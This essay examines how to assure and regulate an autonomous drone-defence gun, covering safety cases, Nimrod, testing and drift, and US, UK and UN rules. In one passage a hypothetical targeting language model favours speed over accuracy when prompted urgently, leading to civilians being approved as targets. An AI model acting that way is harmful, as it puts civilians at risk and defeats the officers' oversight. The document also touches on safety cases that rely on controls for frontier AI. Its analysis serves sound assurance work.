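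| The monitor blocks shots outside the zone or at too low an angle | Runtime: a proof about the monitor, and live tests of the barrel | One fault may disable the gun's sensors and the monitor's together |
| Officers activate the gun only in suitable conditions | Human: 300 planted errors, all caught | Officers may grow less alert over the years |
| The gun stops every drone in at least 90 of 100 attacks | Live: 29 staged attacks in which no drone got through | Real attackers may use different drones |

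The case also needs a reason to believe that these claims together imply the top one. For the harm limit, the reason is that any wrongful engagement must happen in one of the ways the first six claims cover. The hazard analysis supports this, but if the analysts overlooked a way for the gun to do harm, all seven claims could be true and the top claim false.

The claim about attackers is the weakest because its evidence is neither a proof covering every input nor a fair sample of what the gun will meet. Better evidence for the other claims can't make up for this, since one successful trick could bring down an airliner. The authority would gain more from a second red team than from another 20 million ordinary tracks.

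### Notations and guidance

Engineers often draw a case as a diagram. In goal structuring notation (GSN), the top claim sits above the claims that support it, with the evidence at the bottom and notes for definitions and assumptions at the side. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and side notes define the pump, routine use and adequate safety. The supporting claims cover three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

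Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument that engineers tend to mix. A risk argument explains how the design prevents harm, such as why the barrel can't drop below 10 degrees. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as the skill of the people who checked the proof. An operational argument covers what must stay true during use, such as the officers' training. Mixing them produces long, rambling cases in which readers lose sight of the main dangers.

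The University of York publishes guidance for building such cases. Its SACE method has eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design develops. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE derives safety requirements from an analysis of the autonomous system in its surroundings. York's companion guidance, AMLAS, covers a single machine-learning component, from its requirements and training data to its installation in the larger system. The gun's engineers could use AMLAS for the classifier and SACE for the whole gun.

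Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have borrowed the idea, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument for a safety case: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, or that developers can trust the model not to cause it. The first doesn't work for a gun, which is built to destroy things, so the gun's safety case has to combine the other two.

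Feakins and colleagues object that developers usually write these cases after building the model, to justify releasing it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because test aircraft fail to crash. Feakins and colleagues work in the field whose methods they recommend, so they may favor it, but the gun example supports their point. Engineers who begin the case early may notice that the monitor shares a radar with the classifier while it is still practical to give the monitor a separate one.

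### Why multiplying confidences misleads

A commander will want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. One approach is to give each supporting claim a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a case about cyberattacks, whose claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative confidence levels between 60 and 90 per cent to seven components, and the product was only 17 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, confidence in each component would have to be about 99.3 per cent, and a full case has many more than seven components.

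If the authority were 95 per cent sure of each of the seven claims about the gun, and the claims were independent, it could be 70 per cent sure that all seven were true. If one hidden fault, such as a badly calibrated radar, would make them all false together, that figure could be as high as 95 per cent. If only one claim could be false at a time, it would be 65 per cent. The authority can't tell which figure is right from its confidence in each claim alone.

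Multiplying also penalises careful work. Suppose the engineers replace one claim that they are 95 per cent sure of with five more detailed claims, each at 98 per cent. The product for that part falls to 90 per cent, although they now understand the gun better.

Combining arguments can also understate the doubt. If two arguments each leave a 10 per cent doubt that the gun can recognise gliders, multiplying the doubts gives 1 per cent. But if both arguments depend on the same outdated list of gliders, the doubt may still be close to 10 per cent.

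Many practitioners distrust such numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. They relied mostly on review by colleagues, checklists and records of doubts. Diemert and colleagues also cite Graydon and Holloway, who had little success reproducing published examples of confidence calculations and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help justify fielding a critical system.

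Rough probabilities can still help a team decide which doubt to investigate next. When deciding whether to use the system, the commander would learn more from the measured error bounds, the weakest claim and a list of open doubts than from one overall percentage.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a case. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the gun selected a glider. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

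The gun's case contains a defeater of the second kind. A dry run can't test what happens once the gun is firing, and the specification allots two of every ten permitted wrongful engagements to firing too long. That leaves eight for the dry run, which raises the number of flawless tracks required from 21.9 million to 27.4 million and means the test was nine months too short.

Hawkins lists five ways to answer a challenge. For the gun, they might look like this:

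- Show that the challenge is wrong. If a reviewer suspects that the gun fires at kites, testers can fly kites.
- Change the gun or the argument, for example by extending the dry run by nine months.
- Add reasons to trust the evidence, such as an independent check of how testers counted the tracks.
- Add a rule for operation, such as an annual test for officers.
- Monitor the gun in use for signs that the challenge was right.

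*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a central part of building a case. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. A single open question about haze would therefore delay approval of the whole gun. This strict rule prevents a team from using many good results to hide a serious doubt. Some doubts will remain, and the authority has to assess the risk and accept it openly.

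Teams can end up recording doubts for show. One proposed measure of confidence counts how many defeaters a team has resolved, so a manufacturer could improve its score by inventing trivial ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each doubt's rationale, assumptions and severity. The reason for dismissing a doubt matters most, because a later reviewer may find that the reason no longer applies. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to challenge the case, as red teams do the system.

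### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a bay with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. According to his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among these, yet BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. A ministry team later rated the fatal hazard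 "Tolerable", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people who flew and maintained it could have corrected them, but according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), they had no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed. A three-year dry run without a mistake could easily create the same complacency about the gun.

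### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that safety cases encourage it, because engineers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect support. Independent review may not remove this bias. A mailing-list post headed *NYTimes* argues that reviewers have it too, and favors detailed regulations that draw on past experience. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case without the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

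Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a bold statement. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so we can't learn much about safety cases from this comparison alone.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection but reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They admit that the evidence that safety cases work is poor, but say the same is true of most safety activities. Hawkins's remedy is to make developers look for challenges each time they add a layer to the argument, before outsiders review it.

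Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed the name "Risk Cases" to discourage people from assuming the equipment was safe. British military aviation still requires safety cases, and a manual from its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (*MASSC Issue 3*), has a chapter on pitfalls such as those in the Nimrod safety case.

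Detailed regulations based on experience would suit a lift better than the gun, because few weapons of this kind exist to learn from. An assurance case therefore seems worthwhile for the gun, provided that an unresolved doubt can delay fielding. Leveson's criticism is right if the fielding date is fixed whatever the reviewers find.

### What each change invalidates

A case that was sound in January may be wrong by June. The table shows how four kinds of change affect the gun's evidence.

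| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New identification software | Dry run, simulations, red-team results and staged attacks | Proofs about the monitor and decision logic, if nobody has changed their code |
| Retraining the classifier on new data | The same, because training changes the network's weights | The same |
| A new theatre, such as a desert base | Traffic counts, checks of the simulator, and the officers' trials | Proofs about the code |
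| An enemy with new drones or tricks | Red-team results and staged attacks | Traffic counts |

Impact analysis means working out which claims depend on what has changed. With a good diagram, engineers can follow the links upward from the affected evidence, but some links are easy to miss. For example, a new layout for the officer's screen doesn't affect the classifier, but it undermines the trials in which officers caught planted errors. If the engineers decide that a claim still holds, Hawkins wants them to write down why and have somebody review the decision.

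This requires records of which data and software produced each result. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and handling declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but left programme offices to interpret them inconsistently.

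### Regression testing and staged fielding

Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. With 100 computers, testers can replay the dry run's 21.9 million tracks in about six hours. They should examine every track on which the two versions disagree, and add every failure they find to the permanent set of tests. Still, regression tests can't show how an update handles situations nobody has recorded.

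Staged fielding limits the damage from such surprises. Suppose an updated system selects 1 in 10,000 harmless tracks as targets. If the authority installed the update at all 100 bases at once, the guns would attack two harmless objects a day. If it started with one base, the gun there would attack one about every 50 days, but the fault would also take longer to discover.

A better first stage is to run the new version silently at every base while the old version controls the guns. The faulty update would then make about 14 wrong decisions in its first week without hurting anyone. If a new version made none, the authority could try it at one base with the airspace closed, then at ten bases, and then everywhere.

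These stages can also reveal behaviour that looked good only in simulation. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that when DARPA moved its dogfighting AI from a simulator to a real aircraft, test pilots shut it off because of some of the manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that he advised involving operators much earlier.

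A week at 100 bases produces only 140,000 harmless tracks. If the system makes no errors on them, the zero-failure bound shows that its error rate is below about 1 in 47,000, a much weaker limit than 1 in 7.3 million. With monthly updates, the case for each new version therefore has to rely more on the replayed recordings, the monitor and restrictions on use.

### Drift and expiry dates

Drift is a gradual change in the system's inputs or performance. The authority can't wait for wrongful engagements to reveal it, so it needs earlier signs, such as more harmless tracks, more disagreements between sensors or more near-failures. Suppose 100 bases together normally record 14 harmless tracks a week that score above 6 for resembling a drone. If the tracks are independent, chance alone would produce 28 or more in a week only about once in 30 years. A count that high is a good reason to investigate,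 although a single large flock of gulls could also cause it.

It is harder to notice that the gun has become worse at stopping drones. A base that faces ten hostile drones a year may not find out until an attack succeeds. Regular staged attacks with the latest captured drones would give an earlier warning.

An expiry date makes someone check the evidence even when no alarm has gone off. Red-team results might last six months, and traffic surveys and officers' trials a year. The three years proposed in US legislation would be too long for red-team results if the enemy redesigns its drones every few months. A proof about code needs no expiry date, but it lapses as soon as someone changes the code or finds that one of its assumptions is false.

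When evidence expires, the authority can sometimes restrict the gun's use instead of switching it off. If the evidence about fog is out of date, the gun can still operate in clear weather while testers repeat the fog tests.

### Learning from incidents

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) argues that armed forces may be unable to prevent the first accident of a given kind, but can often prevent it from happening again. In one of his hypothetical cases, drones kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, confuses their software. Thorough tests had missed this. Several platoons report similar incidents during a month of operations, but the drones remain in use.

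In another case, a language model helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers word their requests urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. Nobody discovers the problem until an outside organisation reports that many approved targets were civilian.

Kwik proposes using such discoveries in both the formal review of a weapon and decisions about its current use. He presents this as good practice rather than a legal duty. He also assumes that the armed forces have tested the system properly and are acting in good faith, so an army that fields a poorly tested weapon can't excuse the first deaths as a way of learning about its flaws.

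The most useful reports about the gun concern mistakes that hurt nobody. If the classifier wrongly selects 1 in 7,300 harmless tracks and the monitor blocks the shots, 100 bases will produce about 1,000 reports a year. Engineers can look for patterns in these before a mistake gets past the monitor. If one base finds that its gun selects a certain glider, every base with the same software needs to know that day.

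An officer who expects punishment for nearly approving a wrong target may not report it. Haddon-Cave recommended a culture in which people report problems and their superiors treat them fairly, and the gun's crews would need one too.

### Continuous testing and who bears the risk

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. Military software used to receive upgrades every couple of years, but AI may need them in "hours and days, not months and years", he said in a discussion reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the AI isn't updated, an enemy could make it worse than having none. In wartime, he would let specially qualified people test updates in their own units rather than always sending them back to a central facility.

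The objection is that this moves risk from the test range to people in the field. It is weak when the authority runs extra tests after fielding, since these can only improve its knowledge. It is much stronger when less testing is done beforehand because more is promised later. Shanahan himself warns that competition with China could lead to this.

Suppose that in wartime each of the 100 bases faces ten hostile drones a week, and a new enemy design cuts the share that the guns stop from 95 to 60 per cent. An extra 350 drones then get through each week. If 1 in 100 of them kills someone, each week of delay in updating the guns kills three or four people. After a flawless week of silent running, the update could still have an error rate of 1 in 47,000, which would mean three wrongful engagements a week across the bases. Most of the targets might be birds, but shooting down one airliner with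 150 people on board would kill as many people as the update saves in ten months.

The authority can avoid much of this dilemma by closing the airspace around the guns before it installs the update. The people on the bases, who benefit from the update, would then bear most of the remaining risk. If the authority can't close the airspace, it should keep the old version and protect people by other means, such as shelters and human gunners. Units could test updates against local conditions and return to an earlier version immediately. But they shouldn't install an update that hasn't passed the central tests, because too few harmless tracks appear at a single base to reveal a rare and deadly mistake.

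## What governments require before fielding

So far the authority responsible for the gun has set its own harm limit, picked its own red team and judged its own results. Governments also have rules for bringing a weapon into service. Most of these rules name the officials who must approve it but let them decide how much evidence is enough.

### Reviews and tests under Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The current version replaced the 2012 version in January 2023. It was still in force in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described a proposal to write its review process into law.

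The directive's testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Testers must check for unexpected as well as expected behaviour, and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. After the first operational tests, each change to the weapon must be tested to show that it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, such as a new landfill that attracts gulls to an air base.

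Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They examine the design and the plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything other than the target. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three review results. They check, for example, that tests have covered possible enemy actions and that somebody is monitoring the weapon's data and surroundings for changes.

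An approval has no expiry date, but it lapses if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The Department of Defense doesn't define "substantially" in the directive. Retraining the gun's classifier may change every weight in the network but alter its decision on only a few tracks, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether the change is substantial.

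The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing duties. LawAI considers a provision on autonomous weapons waivers one of the most important AI measures in the defense act for fiscal 2026.

### Whether the drone gun needs a senior review

A gun that shoots only at drones over an occupied air base probably doesn't need senior review. The directive exempts a weapon if an operator supervises it, it attacks only objects, it intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks", and it defends an installation with people in it. The gun seems to meet all four conditions. If the authority also let it fire at people who climb the fence, it would need both senior reviews.

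To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must allow its operator to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the gun fires before an officer has had time to recognise a glider and press the abort button, it is doubtful that the gun qualifies. To find out whether it may skip the review, the authority would have to test whether its officers can react in time.

The directive also leaves "time-critical" undefined. A drone that will arrive in 40 seconds surely qualifies, but one that circles the base for half an hour taking photographs may not. Officials have to record their reasons for claiming an exemption, before development and again before fielding.

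An exempt gun still has to go through all the tests, unlike cyber tools, which the directive doesn't cover.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain and China are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but its policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review even for weapons exempt from review by senior officials, and for modifications as well as new purchases.

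The lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For an ordinary gun, the answers depend mostly on the ammunition and the accuracy of the barrel. For the drone gun, the answer to the last question depends on how the software behaves, for example when a glider crosses the zone at dusk, so the lawyers need the test results and someone who can explain them. They also need the operating envelope, because a gun that is lawful over a closed military range may not be lawful beside a flight path.

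Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, a failure rate or a minimum amount of testing. States don't have to publish their reviews or share them with each other, and only a minority are known to carry them out regularly. But the reviews are useful to testers because they can force a decision about conditions of use while engineers can still change the design. A favourable review establishes only that the weapon can be used lawfully, so a commander has to judge each use separately.

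### The Coons-Reed bill

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would put much of the directive into law. The bill would require one review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. It would also require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries".

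The bill is weaker than the directive in some respects. It assigns both reviews to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. That under secretary also oversees the department's research on autonomous weapons, and so would be judging work their own office had promoted. Under the directive, the three officials who sign come from different parts of the department.

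The bill would add a three-year expiry to each verification, but it would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified. If the gun's developers released an update every month and officials considered each one similar enough, a single verification could cover 36 versions.

One of the bill's many exceptions covers operator-supervised weapons that attack only objects in time-critical or saturation attacks. Unlike the directive, the bill doesn't require such a weapon to be defending a base, a ship or anything else with people in it. The bill's testing duty applies only to weapons covered by its general policy, so it wouldn't apply to an exempt weapon such as the drone gun. The directive would still require tests of the gun for as long as the Pentagon kept the directive in force.

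The bill would exempt cyber tools that are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". This exemption is narrower than the directive's blanket exclusion, but the bill doesn't specify who makes the judgement. A tool that can safely isolate infected computers in an office may be deadly in a hospital.

Another exception would allow weapons that no person continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense would have to find, after a review, that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and then notify Congress. Any of the congressional defence committees could block it by objecting within 30 days. The safety and reliability finding is one of the few requirements in these rules that an experiment could test. For the gun, the evidence could come from running the same staged attacks with and without an officer.

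The bill is less clear about whether advisory systems, such as the agent that prepares the base's briefings, need review. Its reviews cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but it exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a stricter bill on the same day, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. It keeps the directive's two panels of three officials and its exemption for weapons that defend bases. But a weapon would lose that exemption if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or "essential civilian infrastructure". The panel would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones in cluttered surroundings.

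The act doesn't define essential civilian infrastructure. A civil airport inside the gun's zone would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a flight path would, since it is only airspace. This matters because the flight path is the main reason to worry about this gun.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a weapon | Three officials before development, three before fielding | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding | Same as the directive |
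| Supervised gun that attacks only drones at a base | No senior review, but must be tested | No review, and no testing duty under the bill | Reviewed if its zone includes dense population or essential infrastructure; must be tested |
| Cyber tools | Not covered | Exempt if reasonably judged non-lethal | Exempt from review |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years | Until the weapon changes materially |
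| Highest permitted failure rate | None | None | None |

The HALO Act's second exemption covers defences that have too little time for a person to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not a "reasonably foreseeable consequence". An authority that has written down how often its gun may attack a crewed aircraft has foreseen that possibility, while one that never calculated the risk could claim that it hadn't. A better rule would set a maximum probability of death or serious injury and require every authority to estimate the probability for its own system. The exemption also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" without making clear whether this means defences against drones or the drones themselves.

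Both exemptions leave the act's testing duties in place. Tests would have to include realistic civilian activity, which for the gun means gliders, air shows and lost pilots. Developers would have to repeat cyber tests every quarter. The Pentagon would also have to check every covered weapon already in service and stop using any that it couldn't certify. That requirement creates a strong incentive to test, but it could leave a base undefended because a record is missing.

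### What happened in the 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's text on autonomous weapons largely followed the Coons-Reed bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and it proposes a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. For the gun, these reports could include the shots that its monitor blocked.

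*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to keep strong limits in the final bill.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee lists a section in Title XV that would update the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Negotiators combined the House version with the Senate committee's, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

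That bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, does not mention the Coons-Reed reviews in any heading of its titles on procurement and on research and testing. If the negotiators kept some form of the reviews, it is more likely to be in Title XV. The committee's approval in June is therefore not evidence that the reviews survived. The bill also does not bind the Pentagon until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

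Section 113, on procurement, covers weapons very similar to the drone gun. It concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" that protect against small drones. Other sections deal with the operational test office's deputy directors and annual reports, a repository for test data, and an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes.

### Cuts to the operational test office

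Those sections follow a dispute about who checks the tests. The armed services have their own test teams, which the office of the director of operational test and evaluation has overseen since 1983. Congress created the office after several scandals, including one over the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had failed its tests. Directive 3000.09 and both Senate bills rely on this office to set standards for testing autonomous weapons or to judge the results.

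In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

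*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just afterwards, and about four by January.

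GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which supports part of Hegseth's case. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise for it. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congress had ordered the office to report on how the cuts affected its work, but the office had missed the deadline by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

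In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They complained that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, so the public could no longer read about faults in major weapons, and that it had lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. They gave the number of civilian posts before the cuts as 126, which is higher than the total in GAO's table, and didn't mention the partial recovery to 45.

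GAO's evidence is about capacity and risk. It doesn't show how many faulty weapons have passed through undetected, because undocumented faults are hard to count. Still, the worry is reasonable for a weapon like the drone gun. A service could buy it through a faster route for prototypes and urgent needs, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. The directive's testing duties would still apply, but nobody outside the service might notice if its red team had too little time.

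### The push for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treated testing and certification as potential obstacles to rapid fielding, and described moving too slowly as riskier than imperfect alignment. It called for a board that could waive any requirement not imposed by law, which would include testing duties set only by directive.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to adapt them as a war changes. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress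 doesn't legislate.

The Senate committee had already proposed a similar command. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the committee's bill, the commander would be the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. This could bring testers closer to the people who use the weapons and let them respond faster to a new enemy drone. It would also put the tests under a commander whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly.

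Delays in fielding can lead to deaths, but that is a stronger reason to speed up some safeguards than others. Running red-team trials at several sites at once saves time without losing evidence. Having fewer people check those trials may save little time, because the services still have to run them, and it makes a flawed trial more likely to go unnoticed.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules on military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover all the ministry's AI, including systems that only give advice, so a British base would have to apply them to its briefing agent as well as its gun. Each part of the ministry needs a senior officer responsible for AI. Projects have to assess their ethical risks, and the most serious go to the highest levels for a decision. The rules also call for testing throughout a system's life. They are broader than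 Directive 3000.09, but project teams still have to decide how reliable each system must be.

NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, NATO also called for a shared approach to testing across the alliance. Each member still makes its own approval decisions under the principles, so two allies could test the same gun and reach different decisions.

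In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, operate without any human control, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to fall under the ban. The drone gun has an abort button, so it would be acceptable under this definition even if it repeatedly fired at the wrong target. The paper calls for human control of acceptable weapons but sets no pass mark for testing them.

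### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of any weapon that uses the technology. A group of government experts later received a mandate to draft elements of an international agreement, which might or might not be binding. The group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026.

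The group works by consensus, so any government can block a rule it dislikes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, but no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force. A treaty would also be hard to enforce through testing alone, because two guns can look identical from outside while running different software, and few armies would let a rival inspect that software's code or read the list of tricks that had fooled it.

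### The missing number

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of wrongful engagements. Directive 3000.09 requires "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set those thresholds.

Military Standard 882E, a general safety standard that the directive requires developers to follow, comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It ranks risks by severity and probability. Under the example figures in its appendix, an accident that could kill people is a high risk if its probability over the life of the equipment is at least 1 in 1,000. If the gun serves for 20 years and just meets the limit suggested earlier, one attack on a crewed aircraft per 10,000 site-years, the probability of such an attack over its life is 1 in 500, which is still a high risk. To leave that category, the gun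 would need a limit stricter than one attack per 20,000 site-years.

A system with a high rating can still be fielded, but a more senior official has to accept the risk. Programmes can also replace the example figures with their own. A single failure rate for every system would make little sense, because a gun in an empty desert can safely make more mistakes than one beside an airport. But a rule could require every authority to publish, or at least record, the failure rate it will accept and its reasons before testing begins, and to show afterwards whether the gun met it.

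Civil aviation already sets such a limit, allowing at most one catastrophic failure of any single type per billion flight hours. If each crewed aircraft spends three minutes within the gun's range, the suggested limit allows one attack per 11 million hours of flying within range. During those hours, the gun would expose passengers to about 90 times the risk that regulators allow for a catastrophic fault in the aircraft's own computers.
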